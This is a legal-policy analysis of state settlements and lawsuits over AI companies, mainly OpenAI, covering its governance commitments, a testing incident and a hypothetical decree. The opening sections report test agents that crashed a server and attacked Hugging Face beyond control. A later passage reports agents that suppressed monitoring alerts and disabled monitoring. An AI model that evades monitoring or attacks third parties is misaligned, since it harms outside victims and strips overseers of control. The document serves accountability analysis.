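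OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. A team noticed agents communicating in May but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack public.

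Not For Private Gain argues that the states had secured commitments about exactly this kind of decision. California's text is narrower. Its mission-only rule binds directors and committee members, but employees made most of the decisions in June and July. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the rule had nothing to apply to. A duty to report serious incidents to the committee within a few days would have filled this gap, but neither state's list of commitments includes one.

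OpenAI brought the committee in after the incident. It told reporters that it was reviewing the incident with the committee and outside advisers, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. In August it paused some training and testing of its Astra models because they might have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Its Preparedness Framework still had no safeguards for that level, and OpenAI said it would update the policy. These steps restrained the company, but it is unclear whether the committee ordered any of them.

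On 16 November Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the incident. The opening pages of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rely on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which allow him to seek civil penalties, rather than on the memorandum, which does not. The suit also confirms that the state had released few of its legal claims a year earlier.

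The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. If that is true, the regular meetings did not give the attorney general the information he wanted, and he had to use subpoenas. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

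### The planned share sale

OpenAI filed preliminary papers in June 2026 that could lead to a public sale of its shares (Associated Press, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). Its finance chief told staff in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

The memorandum does not forbid a sale or require state approval for it. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written consent to create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors. But if it sold ordinary shares and left the Class N rights alone, the sale would probably not trigger the 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the committee's contractual rights will survive. Under the text, they should survive unless the Foundation agrees to change them.

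A sale would put more pressure on the people who hold those powers. The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167bn at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41m that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If halting a release cut that value by 5%, the Foundation would lose more than $8bn on paper, about 200 times its 2025 grants. The mission-only rule forbids committee members to consider this loss, since the Foundation is a stockholder. The states created this conflict by bargaining for a large stake, and they are relying on the rule to control it.

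The Foundation has a right to extra shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold, which makes the conflict worse. The coalition warned that this could lead the nonprofit to favour speed when the public needed caution.

Lévesque (2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*) compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately settle such tensions in favour of financial interests, whatever their legal form. The two formal delays are some evidence against this, but they are a weak test because their length is unknown. A halt that cost OpenAI a great deal of money shortly before or after it went public would be a better test.

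### Smaller agreements

The other agreements set fewer duties, and most leave the company's structure unchanged. Two of the entries below come from private lawsuits against Clearview AI, which built a face recognition service from billions of photographs from the internet.

| Agreement | Claim | Main duties | Length | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI and the ACLU, 2022 | Clearview took faceprints of Illinois residents without consent | No access to its database for most private buyers in the US, or for Illinois public bodies | Permanent for private buyers; five years for Illinois bodies | Does the First Amendment protect making faceprints from public photographs? |
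| Texas and Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Pieces made misleading accuracy claims for a hospital tool | Explain its error measures or have an outside auditor check them; warn customers of harmful uses | Five years | How many errors make a medical AI tool unsafe? |
| FTC and DoNotPay, 2025 | It sold a chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without evidence | Pay $193,000; notify past subscribers; make no such claims without evidence | 20 years | Who is liable when a chatbot gives bad legal advice? |
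| Clearview AI class settlement, 2025 | As in 2022, for people across the country | Give the class a 23% stake in the company's value | Until a sale, share listing or other trigger for payment | As in 2022 |
| Massachusetts and Earnest, 2025 | Its lending models put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage | Pay $2.5m; test the models; adopt written controls; report to the state | No end date announced | When is a neutral variable illegal discrimination? |
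| FTC and Workado, 2025 | It claimed 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI writing | Hold reliable evidence for such claims; notify customers | 20 years | How much testing is enough? |
| Justice Department and RealPage, proposed in 2025 | Its software helped competing landlords align rents | No current private data from rivals; accept a monitor | Seven years | Is it illegal for rivals to share a pricing program? |

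Pieces sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 (a hallucination is a false statement that an AI system makes up). The figure means little unless readers know what Pieces counted. If it counted summaries, a hospital that produced 2,000 a day would expect at most one severe hallucination every 50 days. If it counted individual statements, and each summary contained 20, the hospital could have one as often as every two and a half days.

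Texas required Pieces to explain its accuracy measures but set no maximum error rate. The agreement therefore helps hospitals compare products, while leaving them to judge what is safe. Pieces denied that it had misled anyone.

Massachusetts objected that Earnest, which refinances student loans, used the average default rate at the applicant's college in one of its models. An applicant with a good income and a clean credit record could get a worse result because former students of the same college had failed to repay. The variable put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, even though the model did not use race, because they were more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates. Earnest agreed to test its models for such effects, but no court decided whether using the variable was illegal.

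RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords, using data that competing landlords supply. Under the proposed decree, the software can't use rivals' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data is at least a year old. Older data can show how rents change with the seasons without revealing what competing landlords charge today.

The legal question in the RealPage case is still open. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim over pricing software that Las Vegas hotels used, but that software did not pool the hotels' confidential data. RealPage's software did pool confidential data, so a ruling in its case would have shown whether pooling changes the outcome.

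The Clearview class settlement resembles the tobacco deal more than any of the others do. The company could not afford a large payment, so class members got a share of its future value, which their lawyers put at about $52m, assuming the company was worth $225m. People who sued because Clearview had used their faces now gain when it sells more face recognition, and may get nothing if it fails. More than twenty attorneys general objected, partly because the deal did not restrict what Clearview could do. The 2022 settlement had restricted the company but paid nothing to the people in the photographs.

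San Francisco's city attorney also reached an agreement in 2025 with Briver, which had run a website for making fake nude images of real people. The agreement explicitly banned the company from operating such sites.

### Did later agreements copy earlier ones?

Three duties recur in these agreements. Companies must disclose how their systems work or perform (Pieces, Workado, and OpenAI in its yearly report). They must test their systems or have evidence for their claims (Earnest, DoNotPay, Workado, and Pieces if it chooses an auditor). They must also limit the data they use or the people they sell to (RealPage, Clearview). In several privacy cases, the FTC has required companies to delete models, which is a severe version of the limit on data.

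These duties mostly follow from the legal claims. A company accused of exaggerating its product's accuracy has to explain or prove its figures. A lender accused of discrimination has to test for it, and a firm accused of pooling rivals' data has to stop. Lawyers who had never seen another AI settlement would probably have drafted similar terms. The Supreme Court's rule in the Cleveland firefighters' case also favors such terms, because it requires a decree's terms to relate to the complaint.

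The agreements differ in details that no statute determines, such as how long the terms last, who picks the auditor and how often the company reports. The terms run for five years in Texas, seven in the RealPage decree and 20 at the FTC. Only RealPage must accept a monitor, and only Pieces can choose between an auditor and disclosure. If agencies were copying one another, these details should be similar too.

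Copying is easier to find within a single agency. The DoNotPay and Workado orders last equally long, and both require the companies to contact customers and have evidence for their claims. The FTC had used all these terms for other products long before it brought cases about AI, so it was reusing its own template, as it did with privacy programmes. The California and Delaware terms for OpenAI also match closely, but the two offices worked together on the same transaction.

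Seven agreements are too few to rule out more copying in later ones. Other states may borrow Texas's method of making a company define its error rate, because it takes few resources and fits any consumer protection law. The OpenAI terms would be harder to reuse because they came from the states' power over charities, which no attorney general has over Google or Anthropic. A state could still seek a mission-only rule on safety in a settlement with either company, but it would need a different legal claim.

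## What a settlement of the state lawsuits against OpenAI could fix

On the day Meta settled, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, 2026). Kentucky had already sued Character.AI in the first state action against an AI chatbot (Bloomberg Law, *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, 2026). By mid-November at least twelve states had sued OpenAI.

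### The lawsuits

| State | Filed in 2026 | Main claims | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Deception, negligence, defective product, public nuisance | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation, damages, limits on collecting children's data |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October | False safety claims and misuse of children's data; in Iowa, also the testing of autonomous agents | Remedies under each state's own law |
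| Texas | 23 October | Deceptive trade practices; breach of a state law on children's online safety | A ban on ChatGPT for minors, $10,000 per violation, independent safety reviews |
| California | 16 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance, over the Hugging Face attack | Safer practices, civil penalties, profits from unsafe practices |
| Oregon | 17 November | Misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children | Stronger safeguards and $2.035bn |

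The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Florida alleges that he pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). The state also has an open criminal investigation. According to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, it rests on the unusual theory that a person who had given a gunman the answers ChatGPT gave could be charged as a principal in the crime.

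The eight states that sued in October filed separately but used the same lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Texas also sued Altman personally, and its two counts rest on state consumer and child safety statutes (Bot Mutiny, *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT*, 2026). *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (WBAP, 2026) lists the remedies Texas wants. Attorney General Ken Paxton was running for the US Senate with backing from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026). Paxton's successor takes office in January and can continue, settle or drop the case.

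Oregon's demand comes to about $475 per resident, close to what New Mexico won from Meta at trial and about twelve times what Meta guaranteed California.

Many more states could join a settlement. In June a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, and the company said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026)). The Wall Street Journal put the coalition at 42 members, according to Tech Jack Solutions, so about 30 of them would not have sued. After the Hugging Face attack, a group led by the Iowa Attorney General told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could run them safely.

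### What a trial could decide

OpenAI says publicly that it has done more than its competitors to protect teenagers. In August it released ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, and it says many other AI products lack such protections (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for purposes such as learning and productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Oregon replies that teenagers can easily bypass the new safeguards, and that the teen version did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or eating disorders (OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026)).

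In court, OpenAI will probably argue, as Character.AI did, that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output and that an app is not a product. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* reports that courts have already rejected the argument that chatbots are services. But Judge Conway's ruling in Garcia was provisional and bound no other judge. A trial and appeal in a state case could go further on several questions:

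- **Is ChatGPT a defective product?** Florida argues that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm, and that its risks outweigh its benefits. On the second point, a jury would have to weigh several deaths against everything else that people use ChatGPT for.
- **Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?** Its protection for what other people post fits a social network better than a chatbot, though OpenAI's position improves if ChatGPT only repeated something it found on the web.
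- **Can unsafe testing be a public nuisance?** In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465m opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's claim is closer to a traditional nuisance, such as factory fumes drifting over the neighbours, because the agents attacked a company that had no part in the test.
- **How should a court count violations?** Florida says that tens of thousands of its ChatGPT users are under 13. One violation for each of 20,000 children would mean a penalty of up to $200m. If each child had 100 conversations and the court counted those, the limit would be $20bn.

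A trial might not reach the speech question. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so a state could win by proving that OpenAI's safety claims were false.

Florida says it is making no federal claims, which helps keep its case in state court. State supreme courts could disagree about what their consumer laws require, and a national rule could come only from rulings on OpenAI's federal defences, such as Section 230 and the First Amendment. Private plaintiffs may still get rulings on these questions if the states settle. Courts in California have combined many of the suits that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law has filed against OpenAI, according to Bernard and Hendrix. But those plaintiffs can settle too, as Megan Garcia did.

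### Federal attempts to override state law

The White House had a draft order in November 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws but reportedly put it on hold, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). President Trump signed a similar order that December. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI have both gone to court against Colorado's AI law (Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation and Other AI Developments*). In Congress, the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in March 2026 the White House was still asking for a law to override state rules it considered cumbersome.

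Claims about children are the safest from a federal override. The December order told officials not to propose overriding state child safety laws. Nine of the twelve states suing OpenAI also have Republican attorneys general, whom a Republican administration would presumably rather not antagonise. The states are relying mostly on general consumer law, which long predates AI. California's case is more exposed because a state judge would supervise how a company tests its models, and OpenAI could argue that only the federal government should do that.

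The threat that Congress will override a state's claim lowers the amount of a settlement. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of winning $2bn at trial, and both sides think there is a 20% chance that Congress will cancel the claim first. The expected award falls from $1bn to $800m. The least the state will accept and the most OpenAI will pay both fall by $200m, so they can still settle, but for less.

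A federal override of state AI laws would also make a signed promise more attractive to the states than a statute. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state regulation of airlines did not stop passengers from suing an airline for breaking its own frequent-flyer contract. The same reasoning might protect terms that OpenAI had accepted voluntarily, although a decree negotiated by attorneys general looks more like regulation than a frequent-flyer contract does. OpenAI could also cite the new federal law as a changed circumstance under *Rufo* and ask a judge to relax the decree. The states could reduce that risk by writing into the decree that its duties continue even if Congress overrides state AI laws.

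### A hypothetical settlement, drafted two ways

No settlement with OpenAI exists. The two versions below are invented, including their figures, but many of their terms come from earlier deals. Both assume that OpenAI signs a ten-year settlement with 40 states in 2027. In the fixed version the parties commit to today's remedies, while in the adjustable version they allow for changes in the product.

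| Term | Fixed version | Adjustable version |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Minors get two hours of chat a day, with break reminders; parents get an alert if a chat mentions suicide | Testers posing as teenagers must obtain dangerous self-harm advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts |
| Audits | Yearly, for the attorneys general only | Yearly, published after 90 days without security details |
| Payment | 1% of OpenAI's US consumer revenue | $300m a year |
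| Release | All claims, known or unknown, over OpenAI's AI systems up to signing | Claims over minors' use of ChatGPT, based on facts OpenAI has disclosed |
| Changes | By consent, or under *Rufo* | Conduct terms reopen after 18 months, then every two years |
| Other companies | States seek the same terms from every chatbot company | Companies with fewer than five million US users are exempt |

By 2030, most people could plausibly be giving tasks to agents that work alone for hours instead of chatting with AI, since OpenAI began rolling out autonomous agents inside ChatGPT in October 2026.

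### What agents would do to each term

The time limit would do little to restrict a teenager's use of an agent. A 15-year-old could spend 20 seconds telling an agent to plan a crash diet, order supplements and write excuses for missing meals. The agent might then work for three hours while using only 20 seconds of the teenager's daily allowance. Break reminders would appear on a screen that nobody was watching. The parental alert would cover the agent's web searches only if they counted as "chat", and the two sides could spend years arguing about that word, as the Justice Department and Microsoft did about "integrated products".

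The outcome standard would still make sense, because a dangerous plan is dangerous whether a chatbot describes it or an agent carries it out, but it would be much harder to test. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 attempts with no failures. Software can easily run that many short chats. If each agent test takes an hour in a simulated version of the web, the same check takes 30,000 hours of computing. Agents can also interfere with the people checking them. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone recounts. At the first reopening, the parties would have to rewrite the test and perhaps accept a less demanding threshold.

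Private audits would hide the fact that the tests covered a shrinking part of what teenagers did with AI. Each year the auditor would confirm that the chat limits worked and report no problems to the attorneys general. Researchers and parents could see the gap if the audits were published. But a published report on how testers defeated a safeguard can help others do the same. The 90-day delay before publication gives OpenAI time to fix a flaw, but it may be too short for agents that customers have built into their own systems.

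The revenue share would make states that had called the product dangerous depend on its growth, as the tobacco states depend on cigarette sales. If OpenAI's US consumer revenue were $20bn at signing and agents tripled it, the states' yearly payment would rise from $200m to $600m. A safety measure that cut this revenue by a tenth would then cost them $60m a year. If the drafters had instead based the share on "chatbot subscriptions", the payments could disappear as customers moved to agents. A fixed $300m would avoid both problems, but it would matter little to a company whose revenue had tripled.

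The broad release could do the most damage. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, which described only some of its security incidents. If the states released unknown claims now, they would give up the right to sue over incidents they had never heard of. Suppose an agent planted a flaw in other companies' software during a test in 2026, and nobody found it until 2029. The fixed version would bar the states from suing over that test, but the adjustable version would not, because it releases only claims about minors' use of ChatGPT. Even for those claims, the adjustable release would protect OpenAI only as far as its disclosures went, which would give it a reason to disclose what it knew.

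OpenAI would pay more for the broad release. If both sides thought there was a 5% chance of a $20bn claim nobody yet knew about, the release would be worth about $1bn to OpenAI, and the states would have to forgo roughly that much to keep the right to bring such a claim. But OpenAI knows far more about its own incidents than the states do, so a generous offer for the release should make the states more cautious about granting it.

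The fixed version would also burden newcomers for little benefit. Many agent companies will probably be small firms building on another company's model, and they would have to install chat limits on products with hardly any chat. The adjustable version's exemption would spare them. But a user count is a poor measure of what agents can do, since about 700 agents were enough to attack Hugging Face. If the settlement were reopened, the parties could replace the user count with a measure of how much work a company's agents do.

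If a settlement had no reopening dates, a party that wanted any of these changes over the other side's objection would have to meet the *Rufo* test, which ordinarily bars modifications based on developments the parties foresaw. Everyone involved already expects AI agents to spread, so a state that asked a judge in 2030 to update the chat limits because of agents could lose.

### Designing a decree for revision

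*Destabilization Rights* (2004), by the legal scholars Charles Sabel and William Simon, describes decrees of this kind in litigation over American public institutions, including schools, prisons and police forces. Courts had often issued long lists of detailed orders, which failed when conditions changed or the staff resisted. Sabel and Simon favoured a newer approach in which the parties set broad goals and provisional rules, measure and publish the results, and regularly revise the rules. The people affected take part in the negotiations. Sabel and Simon thought that a court's main contribution was to unsettle an institution closed to outside pressure, so that it had to bargain with the people it had been ignoring.

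Their examples differ from the OpenAI cases in two important ways. Judges had usually found, or were likely to find, that the institution had broken the law, which gave the plaintiffs leverage at each revision, whereas OpenAI has not yet lost in the state cases. OpenAI would also resist publishing details of its safeguards because it must protect its methods from competitors, which a school district does not have to do.

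The Microsoft judgment, with its repeated tests of the protocol documents, comes closest to this model for a technology company. It suggests that revision works best when someone can check progress objectively, but that it can still be slow, since the work took about eight years.

Each side's bargaining power at a reopening date would depend on what happened if they failed to agree. If the old terms lapsed, OpenAI could end a duty by refusing every proposal. If the old terms continued, OpenAI would be content to refuse changes once those terms had become obsolete. Under a better rule, each side would submit a final proposal, and the judge would choose the one that better served a purpose stated in the decree. Both sides would then have a reason to be moderate, because the judge would probably reject an extreme proposal.

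Reopening a decree also lets an attorney general friendly to OpenAI weaken the terms, much as a friendlier FTC dropped the Rytr order. To guard against this, the decree could let any signatory state object to a looser term and require the judge to give reasons for approving one.

### Settle now or wait?

Speed is the most obvious reason to settle. The states sued Meta in 2023 and went to trial in August 2026. At that pace, Florida's case would reach a jury in 2029, and the jury might be judging a product that few teenagers still used. Protection could also come sooner without a settlement. A judge could grant Florida's request for a temporary injunction, and OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens while under investigation and without a decree. But a decree could stop the company from withdrawing such protections later, and the Character.AI bankruptcy showed that this power is worth having.

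A settlement could also include terms that a court might strike down in a statute. Jain defended the Meta deal on this ground, which applies here too because judges have not settled whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Even so, in 2025 California required chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, and senators from both parties introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. A statute would also bind OpenAI's rivals, but a law written specifically for AI would be most exposed to a federal override.

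The third argument is that a settlement can make evidence public, as the tobacco settlements did with the companies' documents. Trials can also do this. When Musk sued OpenAI, the company's president had to read from his private diary to the jury, and Florida quoted the diary in its complaint a few weeks later. A settlement does this better than a trial only if the states insist on publication.

One reason to wait is that little is known. Oregon's attorney general told OPB that no specific incident in the state had prompted his lawsuit. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) takes its account of the warning signs before the attack from the public record, including press reports with anonymous sources. And if teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, as OpenAI says, a two-hour limit copied from Meta's judgment would not affect the average teenager. But that average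 could hide a small group with serious problems. If 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours a day and the rest for under 12 minutes, the average would be 15 minutes. Only OpenAI has the data to show whether such a group exists.

That is a good reason not to copy Meta's terms, but the states could still negotiate a settlement that first gives them access to the data. They could then set numerical limits at the first reopening date, when they would know which teenagers were at risk.

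Weak oversight is a more serious objection, and better drafting won't fix it. Few attorneys general meet the Administrative Conference's 1994 condition for supervised self-regulation, because they lack staff who can judge whether a test of an AI agent is any good. Iowa wanted to hire a private law firm for its investigation of OpenAI. Blankinship, the state's chief deputy attorney general, wrote that the state needed the firm's experience and proposed a contingent fee, which normally depends on the money recovered. Such a fee lets a small office take on a very large company, but it also pays outside lawyers more for a big cash settlement than for a strict audit and gives them less reason to stay involved after the payment.

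Settlement money could pay for some of the missing expertise. Laroia and Slaiman propose that states put part of what they win from technology companies into "digital resilience funds" for public education, independent research, and a team of investigators and auditors shared by several states. They cite the 2016 Volkswagen emissions settlement, which put $2.7bn into a trust that paid for cleaner vehicles, and the opioid settlements, which restrict how the money can be spent. States are better placed to do this than the FTC, because federal law generally sends the FTC's penalties to the Treasury.

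Of Laroia and Slaiman's proposals, the shared team looks most useful. Lawrence wanted about a hundred staff to oversee Meta. At $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $25m a year, about a twelfth of the $300m payment in the adjustable version. The evidence for public education is weaker than Laroia and Slaiman suggest. They credit the "truth" campaign with helping to cut teenage smoking from nearly 23% to below 2%, but the main evaluation attributed only a minor share of the early decline to it.

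The states could get such a fund more easily by agreement than from a judge. Colorado asked for a public education fund in the Google search case, and Judge Mehta refused, partly because the state had not given enough details. OpenAI could agree to a fund that a judge would not order. Laroia and Slaiman expect resistance from inside government, because some attorneys general pay for their own offices with settlement money.

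The last objection is that a settlement lets the largest company help write the rules for its competitors. OpenAI has asked for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", much as Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt its terms. OpenAI can fairly say that other laboratories have had trouble controlling their agents. But the states say it has about half of the US chatbot market, and it can spread the cost of age checks and audits over far more users than a new company can. An exemption for small firms answers part of the objection. The states could answer more of it by hearing from smaller companies, parents and researchers before signing, which the Meta judgment left no time to do.

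The states could also settle some claims and try others. Some of the harms chatbots cause children are already known, and there are safeguards parents could use now, so an adjustable settlement limited to those claims would do more good than waiting until 2029. California and Iowa's claims about agent testing are poor candidates for an early settlement. The states do not yet know what happened in most of the incidents, and a ruling on whether a company is liable for what its agents do during a test would guide every AI laboratory. But waiting is risky, because these are the claims a federal override is most likely to cancel.
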